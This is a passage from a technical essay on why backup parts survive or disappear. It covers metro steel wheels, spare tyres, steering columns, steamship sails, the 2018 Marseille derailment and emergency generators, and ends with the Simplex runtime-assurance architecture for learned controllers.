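| Guiding the train through switches | Flanges of the steel wheels | Small steel wheels in a central channel |
| Holding up the train on a flat tyre | Steel wheels on the rails | Metal rim inside the wheel |
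| Giving the friction brake a surface to press on | Steel wheels (Mexico City) | Two disc brakes on each axle |
| Returning the traction current | Rails | One of the two guide rails |
| Showing the signalling where the train is | Sliding shoes that bridge the rails | Signals from the train, checked by ultrasonic beams |

The replacement in the last row required the most new equipment. Each VAL train continuously transmits a signal, which wire loops in the track pick up. The train also interrupts an ultrasonic beam at stations and the boundaries between sections. The control system compares the signal with the beam interruptions and triggers emergency braking if a train's signal disappears or a train enters an occupied section.

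Other parts have taken over most of the railway wheel's jobs, and only the steel guide wheels remain. They still guide trains through switches, but they are far too small to replace a load tyre. The metal rim, a standby backup, now protects against flat tyres.

A rim probably costs the owner much less than a railway wheel with a matching rail along the whole line, so it can pass the cost rule without doing routine work. But only its low price and any requirements set by the safety authorities protect it from budget cuts. The safety group for the Lille metro studied how to detect under-inflated tyres. The thirteen groups of tests that Anagnostopoulos lists for 1980 cover braking, coupling, collision avoidance and switches, among other things, but none tests running on a flat tyre.

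Ferbeck and Mimoun wanted to detect flat guide tyres from the trackside, because prolonged running on one could burst it and start a fire. On a VAL axle, their sensors measure the position of the metal roller, which gives that small guide wheel an extra job. For bogies with steel wheels beside the load tyres, they proposed measuring the position of the wheel's flange instead. This would give a Paris-type steel wheel another routine job, but it would be easy to move, since they add that any other metal part of the bogie would do.

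### Why Lille chose a different design

Lille's planners wanted small trains at very short intervals, which they thought they could afford only without drivers. Matra won the work in 1972 with a light car on single axles. The car was just over two metres wide, partly because narrow cars need smaller tunnels. Leaving out the railway wheels was one consequence of designing a new vehicle, and Anagnostopoulos mentions no separate decision about them.

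A study by the Paris operator's engineering division found that VAL would cost 15 per cent less to build than a conventional metro and 30 per cent less to run. Driverless operation and narrow tunnels must explain much of the difference, but the study shows that moving the steel wheels' jobs elsewhere did not make the whole system more expensive. So *S* in the cost rule (the yearly price of getting the routine work done another way) cannot have been prohibitive for a new line.

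The first plan had loops at the ends of the line, where trains could turn round without reversing. When the planners lengthened the line and expected more passengers, they replaced the loops with dead-end terminals. Trains then had to reverse across switches at short intervals, so Matra developed a faster switch, which it had tested by the end of 1974. Guiding trains through switches became more important, but the designers did not need to bring back the railway wheel to do it.

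The design is still in use more than forty years after the first line opened. Urban Transport Magazine's *Lille orders automated metros from Alstom and Siemens* (2025) reports an order for 57 new VAL trains from Siemens.

### Sapporo and Busan

Sapporo's metro trains run on tyres along two flat roll ways, with a central guide rail between them. The first line opened in December 1971, two months before the city's Winter Olympics. The central guide rail is a much older idea than the rubber-tyred metro. Robert Thomson's 1846 patent for the pneumatic tyre included a drawing of a railway on which small horizontal wheels ran along the sides of a central rail.

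With a central rail, the same guide wheels can steer the train on plain track and through a switch. The rail cannot simply divide in two at the switch, because the branch for one route would block the tyres of trains taking the other. Part of the rail presumably moves aside when the route changes. The Japan Subway Association's *Sapporo Municipal Subway* mentions the central rail but does not explain how the switches work.

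Sapporo's metro lines seem to differ in how they support a train after a puncture. Cars on the oldest line, the Namboku, have double tyres, so if one tyre of a pair goes flat, the other can probably carry the load for a while, which would make it a duplicate rather than a backup. The two newer lines use single tyres, and it is harder to establish how they provide for a flat. Sapporo also has trackside detectors that measure the load on a train's left and right wheels as it passes over them and signal a puncture if the two differ too much.

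Busan's line 4, a driverless line that opened in 2011, has a concrete slab with steel I-beams as guide bars and no ordinary rails. Trains of this general type often have extra guide wheels that engage a movable guide at switches, and a solid ring inside each tyre. Busan's trains may well have both, but public descriptions of the line aren't detailed enough to confirm either. The line is mainly useful as evidence that another group of engineers built a rubber-tyred line without railway track.

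### No known case of an existing line removing its steel wheels

Lille, Sapporo and Busan all built new lines without railway wheels. No existing Paris-type line is known to have removed its railway wheels. An obscure trial could have escaped notice, but a full conversion would be hard to miss because the operator would have to replace every switch. Vossloh's brochure *A full range of turnouts for Metros* lists separate switches for ordinary rubber-tyred metros and for VAL.

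The cost rule predicts this pattern, because *S* is far higher on a working line than on one still being designed. Converting a line would also require running two incompatible fleets during the changeover.

Even so, engineers can leave steel wheels out of a new line, but that doesn't make it likely that they will. Marseille opened its metro in 1977 and Lyon in 1978, both with steel wheels, although the French government had approved VAL in principle in 1975. Lausanne opened a steep new line in 2008 with trains based on a Paris model and ordinary rails between the roll ways. A proven design with existing suppliers is attractive in itself, so the routine work that steel wheels do cannot fully explain why they survived in these cities.

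### The spare tyre

Carmakers have stopped supplying a spare tyre with a large share of new cars. The spare is a standby backup for a flat tyre, a failure that a metro's steel wheels also cover. The American Automobile Association (AAA) reported in 2015 that 36 per cent of that year's new models had no spare as standard, up from 5 per cent in 2006. Its figure for 2017 was 28 per cent. In Britain, the breakdown service RAC found in 2024 that only 8 of 313 new models came with a spare as standard. Buyers can often add one as an option, so the number of cars carrying a spare is somewhat higher.

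Carmakers leave out the spare partly to save weight. AAA estimated that replacing it with a kit of sealant and a small compressor saves about 30 pounds (14 kilograms). That is little in a 1.5-tonne car, but fuel-economy rules push carmakers to look for small savings. Leaving out the spare also saves the cost of a wheel and frees space, which is especially useful in cars with large batteries. Some models instead have run-flat tyres, whose sidewalls are stiff enough to support the car for a limited distance.

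Sealant kits only partly replace the spare tyre. AAA tested common kits and found that they worked only when the puncture was in the tread and the object that made it was still in place. They could not repair a blowout or a damaged sidewall. AAA put the cost of using a kit at up to 300 dollars and found that kits expire after four to eight years. In 2017 it reported that more than 450,000 members had needed help with a flat tyre in the previous year and had no spare.

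In the cost rule, drivers bear a real loss when a car has no spare tyre, but the carmaker counts very little of it. The carmaker doesn't compensate a driver who waits two hours for a tow truck, and few buyers look under the boot floor before signing. Regulations protect many standby backups, such as emergency generators, but fuel-economy rules helped remove the spare by making its weight more expensive for the carmaker.

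A car's spare tyre and a metro's steel wheels both cover a flat tyre, so comparing them suggests, but does not show, that the metro kept its steel wheels because they also do routine work. The consequences of a flat tyre are very different in the two cases. A car usually stops at the roadside, whereas a metro train that cannot move blocks a tunnel and everyone behind it. A metro operator would have a strong reason to keep some provision for flat tyres even if it never did any routine work, as VAL's metal rims suggest.

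### The steering column

For about a century, a metal column connected the steering wheel of nearly every car to its front wheels. In Infiniti's Q50, which went on sale in 2013, sensors instead measure how far the driver turns the wheel, and computers command electric motors that steer the car. Infiniti kept a column with a clutch in it. In normal driving the clutch is open, so the column transmits nothing. If the electronics fail, the clutch closes and the driver steers mechanically.

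The electronics had taken over the column's routine work and left it as a standby backup.

UN Regulation 79, the steering standard that many countries apply, traditionally required a mechanical link, on the view that a sufficiently strong one would not fail. A revision in the mid-2000s dropped the requirement. According to its introduction, steering without a column could make crashes less dangerous for the driver and make it easier to build left-hand-drive and right-hand-drive versions of the same car. Infiniti's clutch therefore went beyond what the revised regulation required, but the company had good reason to reassure buyers, and perhaps itself, about an unfamiliar kind of steering.

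Other makers later left out the mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels. Tesla began delivering the Cybertruck without one in late 2023, and the Chinese company Nio followed with the ET9 in 2025. These cars replace the mechanical backup with duplicate motors, electronics and power supplies, so that steering continues if one set fails. The duplicates avoid the weight and bulk of a steering column, but a software error could in principle affect both sets at once, whereas it could not stop a metal shaft from turning.

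Like the Paris steel wheels, the column stayed as a backup after a new technology took over its main job. But the steel wheels still guided trains at every switch, while the column had nothing to do on an ordinary day. Cars without the column were on sale about ten years after the Q50 appeared, whereas the steel wheels have lasted for seventy years. This difference is what one would expect from the argument about routine work, although two histories from such different industries cannot establish the cause.

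### Sails on steamships

Sails are a harder case for the argument, because they did useful work and disappeared anyway. For most of the nineteenth century, ocean steamships had masts and could set sails if an engine or propeller shaft broke. On ordinary days, the sails saved coal and helped steady the ship. On some long early voyages they were almost necessary, because a ship could hardly carry enough coal for the whole distance and a paying cargo.

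Better engines reduced the value of that work, because a steamer that burned less coal also saved less by setting its sails. The compound engine used the same steam twice, first at high pressure and then at low pressure. Alfred Holt's compound steamers of 1866 could travel from Britain to Mauritius, about 8,500 miles, without taking on more coal. Triple-expansion engines, which used the steam three times, cut coal use further from the early 1880s. The economic historian C. Knick Harley showed in 1971 how falling coal consumption also let steamers displace sailing ships, on short routes first and on long ones later.

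Higher speeds also made sails less useful. With a 15-knot wind directly behind it, a ship moving at 8 knots has 7 knots of wind in its sails, but at 20 knots it has a 5-knot headwind. Sails helped a fast liner only in a strong wind from a favourable direction, and the masts and rigging added drag the rest of the time.

Yet some liners kept their sails after most of the coal saving had gone. Cunard's *Umbria* and *Etruria*, which entered service in the mid-1880s, were fast ships with one propeller each and the last of the company's Atlantic liners to have auxiliary sails. A broken shaft left a single-propeller ship without engine power. This happened to *Umbria* in mid-Atlantic in December 1892, and the ship lay disabled for days while the engineers repaired the shaft.

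Large liners with two propellers appeared from 1888. Each propeller had its own engine and shaft, so a breakdown in one no longer left the ship without power. White Star's *Teutonic*, which entered service in 1889, had two propellers and no sails. If single-propeller liners kept their sails in case the engine broke down, then sails were still needed for emergencies after their routine use had ended, and were dropped only when a second engine could provide that cover. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the argument about routine work.

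The dates do not prove this explanation. Coal consumption, speed and reliability all changed within about 25 years, and shipowners may also have kept masts because passengers and insurers expected them. But in the cost rule, a more reliable primary lowers *p*, the chance of needing the backup, and it can also lower *S* if the routine work consisted of helping the primary. More durable metro tyres would not lower *S* in this way, because they still could not guide a train through a switch.

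Sails could also be dangerous on warships, which was another reason to remove them. HMS *Captain*, a British turret ship with low sides and a full set of masts and sails, capsized in a gale in September 1870, killing nearly 500 people. HMS *Devastation*, which joined the fleet in 1873, had two propellers and no sails. The loss of *Captain* made masts much harder to defend, but it did not cause the change, because the navy had designed *Devastation* before the disaster. In the cost rule, *K* has to include any harm the backup does while nothing has failed.

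### What decided the outcomes

Routine work best protected a backup from removal when moving that work elsewhere was expensive and the equipment was already in service. Both were true of Paris-type metros, and none is known to have removed its steel wheels. Moving the work was much less expensive for Lille, because its engineers were designing the track, trains and signalling together. The trains still needed steel guidance at switches, but it did not have to come from a wheel that could also carry a car.

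Sails lost their protection from removal because better engines made their routine work less valuable, even though no new part took over that work. A second engine eventually took over the emergency job. The value of a backup's routine work when it is installed is therefore a poor guide to how long that work will protect it.

For standby backups, the outcome depended more on who bore the loss and what else could cover it. Carmakers could drop the spare tyre and leave drivers with an inferior kit. They could not drop the steering column without providing another way to steer after a failure, because a car that cannot steer is dangerous and no regulator would approve it. Removing a part can therefore reduce protection, as with many spare tyres, or only change how designers provide it. Knowing whether VAL has railway wheels is not enough to establish whether its rims protect passengers as well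 as railway wheels do.

Sails are also a partial exception to the rule that backups needed for routine work disappear only in new designs. Owners removed masts from ships already in service, and the British navy removed the sailing rig of the battleship *Inflexible* in 1885, only a few years after commissioning the ship. But *Inflexible* was a steam warship that used its sails mainly to train the crew. By then it no longer needed sails for routine work, so it could go to sea the next day without them.

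## Whether a backup kept for its routine work still works as a backup

The trains still have steel wheels because they cannot get through a switch without them. Needing the wheels at switches does not guarantee that they could support a full car after a puncture. Routine work can help, because daily use gives a part's faults more chances to show. But it can also cause wear and require extra equipment that fails in its own ways, and engineers may come to design the part only for its everyday job.

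### How use reveals faults

Suppose that a part develops faults at an average rate of *λ* per year, and that none of them shows until somebody checks. A technician checks the part every *T* years and repairs whatever is wrong. If faults are rare, the chance that one appears between two checks is about *λT*. It is as likely to appear early in that period as late, so on average it goes unnoticed for half of it. The part is therefore out of order for a fraction of the time equal to about

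*λT*/2.

Engineers call this fraction the average *unavailability*. It is also the chance that the part fails if an emergency comes at a random moment. The approximation is accurate only when *λT* is small. The exact expression for a constant fault rate is 1 − (1 − e<sup>−*λT*</sup>)/*λT*.

The table applies this to an imaginary part that develops 0.1 faults a year, or one in ten years.

| How the faults come to light | Average unavailability |
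|---|---|
| A yearly check finds all of them | 5% |
| Weekly use reveals all of them | 0.1% |
| Weekly use reveals half, and a yearly check finds the rest | 2.55% |
| Weekly use reveals half, and nobody looks for the rest in 40 years | 57% |

In the third row, weekly use only halves the unavailability. Nearly all of what remains comes from faults that routine use cannot reveal, so hourly use would make almost no difference. In the last row, the backup does its routine job perfectly every week but would stop less than half of the losses the owner keeps it to prevent.

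Passing through a switch tests a steel wheel's flange and how the wheel is attached, but not whether the wheel can carry a car. The switch would probably reveal a badly worn flange, but might not reveal a crack that opens only under several tonnes. The rails can also go untested under load. On plain track in Marseille, only the sliding shoes touch them, so a weak fastening could hold for years without ever bearing a heavy load. In Mexico City's workshop, cars roll on their steel wheels, which partly tests the wheels but not the rails out on the line.

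Inspections cover some of this gap. BEA-TT reports that the Marseille operator, RTM, overhauls its bogies every 600,000 kilometres, or about every eight years. An overhaul can find a cracked wheel whether or not the wheel has been in regular use, but the fault is then found through the inspection programme rather than the routine work.

### Amazon's case against rarely used fallbacks

Software engineers face the same problem with code that runs only when something else has failed. Jacob Gabrielson, who had worked at Amazon for 17 years, explains in an essay for the company why its teams almost never rely on such code. He uses "fallback" to mean a different mechanism for getting the same result, such as airport staff writing gate numbers on whiteboards when the display boards fail. In *failover*, by contrast, another copy of the same equipment repeats the task.

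Gabrielson's first complaint is that fallbacks are hard to test realistically. A programmer can make a request for memory fail on purpose, but a real request usually fails because the whole machine has run out of memory, and the fallback then has to run on that machine. A bug in the fallback can stay hidden for years, until the people who wrote the code have forgotten how it works. The fallback is also usually worse than the primary in some way, or the system would use it all the time, so it adds a slow or clumsy component to a system that is already in trouble.

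His main example is an outage of Amazon's shopping site in about 2001. A new feature showed how quickly each product could ship, using a supply-chain database that could not keep up with the site's traffic. The team therefore added a cache, a store of ready answers, to every web server. If the cache failed, the server would query the database directly. This worked for several months, until all the caches failed at around the same time, every server queried the database, and the database locked up. Customers could not load any pages, whereas without the fallback they would only have lost the shipping times. Amazon's warehouses around the world also came to a halt because they depended on the same database.

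The fallback code had hardly ever run, but the warehouses needed the database for their ordinary work. That use had shown that the database could serve the warehouses, but not whether it could serve the whole website as well. A steel wheel that guides trains all day is in a similar position, although Gabrielson does not discuss such cases. The emergency job also stopped the database's routine work, which cannot happen with a backup that has none.

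Gabrielson would rather put the effort into making the primary more reliable. Failing that, he suggests letting the program that made the request try again, or sending out data before it is needed. Amazon's cloud service, for example, sends its customers' machines security credentials that stay valid for many hours, so the machines can keep working if the system that sends them breaks down. If a fallback is essential, Gabrielson advises engineers to run it as often as possible in production. They could run it continuously alongside the primary and choose at random between the two answers, though he would then call it failover rather than fallback.

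*Modes Considered Harmful* (2006), an earlier essay from an internal Amazon blog, has a simpler example. A program sends messages to another service and saves them to disk only when that service does not respond. By the time this first happens, the disk may be full or somebody may have deleted a settings file. The proposed remedy is to save every message before sending it. This is slower when the service is responding, but it means the backup routinely does the same job it would do in an emergency.

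Amazon's experience is hard to generalise from. One major outage does not show how often fallbacks elsewhere work unnoticed, and a metro cannot abandon a train with a flat tyre the way a website can drop a request. The advice to exercise an essential backup is easier to apply elsewhere, but the exercise does not have to come from routine work.

### Emergency generators

Nuclear power stations have diesel generators to power cooling and other safety equipment if the outside electricity supply fails. The generators serve only as backups, and stations keep them despite budget pressure because regulators require them. Operators start them on a schedule to check that they work.

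The Idaho National Laboratory compiles the American results. In *System Study*, Ma (2025) counted 8 failures in 3,828 attempts to start a generator in 2024, or about 0.2 per cent. Ma also counted 9 failures in 3,325 attempts to connect a generator to its electrical load and run it for the first hour, and 6 failures in about 7,600 hours of running beyond the first hour.

Tests account for more than 95 per cent of the starts, so these figures might overstate the generators' reliability. *Enhanced Component Performance Study* (Ma, 2023) therefore looked separately at unplanned demands between 2003 and 2022 in which safety equipment had lost its normal power.

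| Task in a real demand | Attempts or hours | Failures expected from the general record | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | 597 attempts | 1.3 | 0 |
| Taking up the load | 347 attempts | 1.1 | 1 |
| Running after the first hour | 5,346 hours | 6.3 | 4 |

The generators did about as well in real demands as expected from the tests. With no failures in 597 starts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.5 per cent, so the data rule out a large hidden problem but not a small one.

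The formula gives a rough estimate of how much the tests contribute. In 2022, 234 generators made 3,868 starts, or about one every three weeks per generator. If all failures to start came from faults that develop while the engine stands idle, a full interval's faults, *λT*, would have built up by the time of a test, but on average only half as many by the time of an emergency at a random moment. On that assumption, a generator would be unable to start about 0.1 per cent of the time under the present schedule, and nearly 2 per cent of the time if operators tested it once a year. The real difference is probably smaller, because some failures come from the strain of starting.

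Testing also has drawbacks. In 2024 the generators were out of service for tests or maintenance for about 1.4 per cent of the time that their reactors were running, which is several times the rate of failed starts. But operators know about these periods and can avoid taking out two generators at once. People also make mistakes during maintenance, and Ma lists human error among the most likely causes of generator failures. At the Calvert Cliffs station in Maryland, according to Nuclear Engineering International, a generator shut down with a failed cylinder during a routine test because of foreign material, which would have been much worse during a power cut.

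A backup with no routine work can be in excellent condition if somebody pays for frequent tests that resemble the emergency. Starting a generator and running it under load for an hour tests much of what it must do in a power cut. A steel wheel's routine passage through a switch is not a similar test of what it must do after a puncture. A metro could run one by letting the air out of a tyre on an empty train and driving it along the line at night. BEA-TT mentions no such test in Marseille, but it was investigating other parts of the train.

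### Track built for guiding

Even a backup with no faults can be unsuited to an emergency because engineers designed it for its everyday job. One example comes from the rubber-tyred lines of Paris, though it concerns the rails more than the wheels.

In 2010 planners were working on about 155 kilometres of new automatic metro lines around Paris. One line was to share a long stretch of track with an extended line 14, whose trains run on tyres, so the planners needed to know whether ordinary steel-wheeled trains could use track built for tyres. FG Consultant's *Choix techniques du projet de transport du Grand Paris* (2010), a technical paper for the public debate on the project, lists the obstacles.

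On ordinary track, the rails are 1,435 millimetres apart and tilt at 1 in 20. The rails for a rubber-tyred train's steel guiding wheels are 1,440 millimetres apart and have no tilt. An ordinary metro also draws current from a third rail, which would obstruct the equipment beside the roll ways.

The switches, whose rails only guide rubber-tyred trains, were a more serious problem. FG Consultant concluded that steel-wheeled trains could not run over the existing switches in regular service, because the switches would not transfer the load properly at the blades or at the crossing. At the *crossing*, one rail cuts across another, and a loaded wheel has to pass from one piece of rail to the next over the gap left for the flanges.

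Line 14 stayed on tyres. Converting it to steel wheels would have meant replacing all ten of its switches, which would have required night work and reduced services. The operator would also have had to regrind the rails to the 1-in-20 tilt and fit the existing trains with new sliding shoes to match. For both kinds of train to share the line permanently, manufacturers would have had to design a new range of switches that suited both.

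Line 14 opened in 1998 and, unlike the lines that RATP converted to tyres, never had older steel-wheeled trains, so its switches didn't need to carry them. The rails still guide trains, but they can no longer carry ordinary trains through a switch. The model of duplicate genes has much the same gap between routine work and backup.

FG Consultant was considering trains that put their whole weight on the rails every day. A rubber-tyred train with one flat tyre is a much easier case, because it puts only part of its weight on one steel wheel and staff can send it slowly to the workshop. When Vossloh supplied new switches for Marseille in 2015, BEA-TT reports, its safety study found both rolling on the steel wheels and guiding by them safe. The emergency ability therefore seems to have survived in Marseille because engineers deliberately checked it, since everyday traffic would not have revealed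 its loss.

### The Marseille derailment

Three years after Vossloh renewed the switches at Marseille's Sainte-Marguerite terminus, a train derailed on one of them without any tyre having failed first. The accident began with a sliding shoe, one of the parts that return the traction current through the rails, and with wear from everyday traffic at a crossing.

At one switch behind the station, 218 trains a day took the diverging route and 2 went straight on. The flanges of the diverging trains rubbed against the side of a short piece of rail at the crossing and wore its rounded edge sharp. Their sliding shoes wore down the point of the crossing but did not slide over the top of the short rail, which only the straight-on trains used, so it ended up about 1.7 millimetres too high relative to the point. This wear made the straight route dangerous, because a shoe could sink onto the worn point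 and then hit the sharp edge from the side.

A blow of this kind probably broke the aluminium arm of a shoe on train B14. A connecting rod still held the pieces together, so the damage was not visible and the train stayed in service. At 8.25 am on 21 December 2018, it left Sainte-Marguerite with passengers on board and reached 44 km/h. The rod broke as the train crossed the switch beyond the platform, and the sole of the shoe, the part that rubs along the rail, fell into the crossing and jammed there. A steel wheel under the second car rolled up onto the sole and came off the rail, taking its bogie with it. The bogie pushed the live guide bar against the neighbouring track, causing a short circuit that cut the power and stopped the train.

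The jolts and two falling ceiling grilles, each weighing about 15 kilograms, injured 15 people. Staff helped 143 people off the train in about 19 minutes, and the line reopened the next afternoon. The driver and the control room first assumed that a tyre had burst. A tyre on the derailed bogie had burst, but the accident had also disabled its backup, the steel wheel beside it, which no longer had a rail underneath.

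Police had seized the fallen shoe, so the investigators worked mainly from later breakages, which continued at about one a month. Two rounds of track repairs did not stop the breakages, which ended only after RTM began grinding down the sharp edges in September 2019. This is good evidence that those edges were the cause. But a few weeks later RTM also rebuilt the worn crossings with new metal, so BEA-TT could not tell whether the sharp edges caused the breakages alone or only in combination with other wear.

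Shoes had broken occasionally throughout the metro's forty years. In 2011 staff found one in a switch, where it was blocking the blades, and the operator's annual report described this as part of a series of lost shoes and track damage. RTM treated the losses as a maintenance expense. Track workers sometimes picked up fallen shoes that were not in the way, and nobody saw them as a danger. During an overhaul of about 1,000 shoes in 2017 and 2018, a contractor found nine cracked or broken parts, replaced them and threw them away. The number of broken arms rose from zero or one a year to six in 2018.

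The engineers' documents had the same gap. A 2009 hazard analysis included a collision with an object that had fallen from a train, but it treated the shoes only as electrical equipment, not as something that could fall. The specification for the 2015 switches contained no requirements for the shoes, and the safety study that checked the steel wheels did not cover them either.

Two kinds of routine work contributed to the derailment. The flanges wore the edge sharp while guiding trains, and returning the current required shoes on the rails in front of the steel wheels. Neither would have happened if the wheels and rails had been used only when a tyre went flat. But daily traffic had also revealed the shoes' weakness many times before anyone was hurt. The formula *λT*/2 assumes that people repair a fault once they have seen it, but in Marseille they replaced the broken shoes without fixing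 the cause.

### Another broken shoe in 2025

RTM now measures wear on three crossings every month, and has added another shoe test on the approach to Sainte-Marguerite and a detector for dragging parts behind the station. *Perte d'objet sous caisse* (Ramirez and Tlili, 2025), a set of slides for a meeting of French operators, describes how the detector caught a damaged shoe on the evening of 7 February 2025. The controller had the passengers leave the train and sent it away empty, at no more than 25 km/h through the switches. Staff found the missing sole beside the track just over an hour later. The interruption lasted ten minutes.

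The crossing that caused the damage was not one of the three that RTM measured monthly, and its uneven wear was within the manufacturer's limit of 5 millimetres. Ramirez and Tlili call the 2018 and 2025 breakages completely independent, because the arm broke in 2018 and the fixings of the sole broke in 2025. That seems too generous, since both times a shoe struck the side of a rail at an unevenly worn crossing. The detector worked, but the wear limits did not prevent the impact, and RTM has since proposed also checking the depth of the grooves and the roundness of the edges.

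A table that BEA-TT updated in 2026 lists all five of the recommendations and requests that followed the derailment as closed. After the derailment, STRMTG surveyed the operators of rubber-tyred metros and learned that French lines outside Marseille also lose shoes. It judged the risk serious but very unlikely to lead to an accident, and in 2022 it asked all metro operators to keep formal records of parts that fall from their trains.

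### Why some industries keep protection separate

Designers of chemical plants and nuclear power stations generally try not to give safety equipment everyday work. IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries, calls for the safety system to be separate from the ordinary control system unless the control system meets the same safety requirements. IEEE 603, an American standard for nuclear power stations, requires that failures in other systems cannot stop the safety system from acting.

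The main reason is that one fault in a shared part can both cause an emergency and disable the protection against it. For example, if a tank's only level sensor sticks at "half full", the control system keeps pumping. A safety system that relies on the same sensor leaves the inlet valve open, so the tank overflows.

Suppose a sensor sticks once in ten years on average. If the control and safety systems share one sensor, every such fault causes an overflow, so the plant can expect 0.1 overflows a year. If the safety system has its own sensor, which a technician checks yearly, the control sensor still sticks 0.1 times a year, but the safety sensor is out of order only 5 per cent of the time. The plant can then expect 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 overflows a year, or one in 200 years, provided the two sensors fail independently. Constant use does reveal the shared sensor's faults quickly, but only by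 causing overflows.

Separation also protects the safety system from changes made by the people who run the plant. Engineers often adjust control systems to improve output, install new software or work around a broken instrument, and any of these changes could damage a safety function that shares the equipment. A safety system with only one job is simpler to verify, and staff have fewer reasons to change it.

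Neither standard bans sharing altogether. IEC 61511 deals mainly with devices whose failure would cause the emergency, and even these may do both jobs if an analysis shows the overall risk is acceptable. Under IEEE 603, equipment that does both jobs counts as safety equipment and must meet the stricter rules. If a single fault could both cause an emergency and block the normal response to it, designers must provide other protection.

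These standards do not apply to metro wheels, but their reasoning helps to explain why the arrangement in Marseille is mostly sound. A worn flange can derail a train at a switch, but it does not normally puncture a tyre, so the fault that impairs the backup is not normally the one that creates the need for it. A level sensor that serves as its own backup is the opposite case, because if it sticks, the same fault creates the need for the backup and disables it, however often the sensor is used.

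The best objection to the doctrine is that routine use shows whether a backup works without extra testing, and a separate backup loses this benefit. A safety valve may go unused for years, and if it seizes, the owner finds out only from a test or an accident. The owner therefore has to rely on tests, which the cost pressure Rasmussen describes threatens as much as the valve itself.

Plants can recover some of this information without merging the two systems. Two separate sensors on one tank should agree, so a computer can compare them continuously and raise an alarm when they differ, even though the safety sensor controls nothing on an ordinary day. Valves are harder to test. Many plants move a safety valve through part of its travel while production continues, which shows that the valve isn't stuck but doesn't show that it would shut off the flow completely. Like a steel wheel at a switch,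 the valve has done only part of its emergency job. Operators have to wait until the plant is shut down to test the rest by closing the valve all the way.

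## How a fallback controller takes over from a learned controller

A fallback controller has to take charge of a moving machine and bring it somewhere safe, which it can do only if it gets control early enough. Many systems that pair a conventional controller with a learned one address this with the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out in 2001. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation whose committee Sha chaired, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system stays as safe as the first and gains the features of the second.

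Simplex requires safety proofs only for the conventional parts, so engineers don't have to prove that the learned controller is safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) notes that commercial aviation demands strict evidence about any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours, and that neural networks are often too complex for proofs of that kind. Because the Simplex proofs don't cover the network, engineers can retrain it or replace it with a larger one without redoing the safety analysis.

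### The recoverable region

In normal operation, the learned controller runs the machine and the fallback controller stands by. A third part, the *monitor*, determines many times a second which of the two controls the motors and brakes.

The monitor decides when to hand over based on the machine's *state*, the quantities that determine what the machine can do next, such as its position and speed. The *recoverable region* is the set of states from which the fallback controller can still keep the machine safe. It is smaller than the set of states in which nothing bad has happened yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which is still undamaged but cannot brake in time. The monitor therefore has to hand over by the time the machine reaches the edge of the recoverable region.

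The region belongs to a particular fallback controller. Stronger braking enlarges it, and a fallback that can only steer gently has a small one.

Engineers can calculate the region in advance, so the monitor only has to check whether a state lies inside it. For a machine with many variables, the calculation is often impractical or yields a region much smaller than the true one. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the fallback's manoeuvre in every cycle and check that it ends safely. This works for more complicated machines but takes more computing on board, and the prediction gets less accurate the further ahead it reaches.

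### One control cycle

A digital controller works in cycles, typically between ten and a few hundred a second. In a Simplex system, each cycle has four steps:

1. The sensors measure the current state.
2. The learned controller computes a command, such as an amount of braking.
3. The monitor uses a model of the machine to predict the state that this command would lead to by the next cycle.
4. If the predicted state is inside the recoverable region, the command goes to the machine. If not, the fallback controller's command goes there instead.

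A short argument shows why the machine stays safe. Write *x* for the state, *u* for the learned controller's command, *b*(*x*) for the fallback's command and *F*(*x*, *u*) for the state one cycle later. The recoverable region *R* contains no unsafe states, and it has the property that

if *x* is in *R*, then *F*(*x*, *b*(*x*)) is also in *R*.

So the fallback can never take the machine out of *R*. The learned controller cannot either, because the monitor passes on *u* only if *F*(*x*, *u*) is in *R*. A machine that starts in *R* therefore remains in *R* after every cycle. This is true however *u* was computed, even if the network produced random numbers.

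A safe takeover requires that the sensors measure the true state, the model predict the next state correctly, and the fallback's command take effect within a known time. Engineers allow for small errors by handing over before the machine reaches the edge of the region from which the fallback can recover. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, adds that faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple fallback. If the learned controller crashes the only onboard computer, for instance, the fallback stops working too.

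### A braking example

Suppose a vehicle is moving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its fallback controller brakes at 5 m/s², and the brakes take hold 0.2 seconds after the hand-over. From a speed *v*, the vehicle needs a distance of

*d* = 0.2*v* + *v*²/(2 × 5)

to stop. At 20 m/s that is 4 metres during the delay and 40 metres of braking, or 44 metres in all, and the monitor must hand over before the gap falls below that. If it checks ten times a second, the vehicle covers 2 metres between checks, so on a steady approach the hand-over comes at a gap of between 44 and 46 metres.

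The learned controller may be able to brake at 8 m/s². With the same delay, it would need only 4 + 25 = 29 metres to stop, 15 metres less than the fallback. But the monitor cannot let it use that difference to brake later, because if it then failed to brake, the fallback would take over too late. The learned controller can keep control only by slowing down sooner than it needs to. When the gap is 29 metres, the vehicle must be doing no more than about 16 m/s, whereas it could still be doing 20 m/s if the learned controller could be relied on to brake. The fallback's gentler braking makes the vehicle slow down earlier on every approach, even when the learned controller does nothing wrong.

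The same figures show what happens when one of the assumptions fails. In each row, the monitor hands over at a measured gap of exactly 44 metres.

| Actual conditions | Missing distance | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | None | No impact |
| The true gap is 3 m shorter than measured | 3 m | 5.5 m/s |
| The brakes take 0.5 s to respond | 6 m | 7.7 m/s |
| A wet road limits braking to 4 m/s² | 10 m | 8.9 m/s |

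In the last three rows the proof is still valid, but it assumes better sensors, brakes or grip than the real vehicle has. To allow for all three errors at once, an engineer would have to set the hand-over at 63 metres, more than twice the distance the learned controller needs.

### Sha's 2001 design and the Boeing 777

Sha explains the idea with the example of sorting a list. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They run the fast one first, then use a small verified routine to check that its output is in order and that no item is missing. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow one sorts the list, so the result is always correct and usually quick.

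Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 paper, both titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, give a slightly different version, in which the fast program's output always passes through the slow one. This adds little computing time, because the slow program needs only one pass over a list that is already in order. Both versions give the right answer, but in this one the slow program works on every list instead of standing by as a backup.

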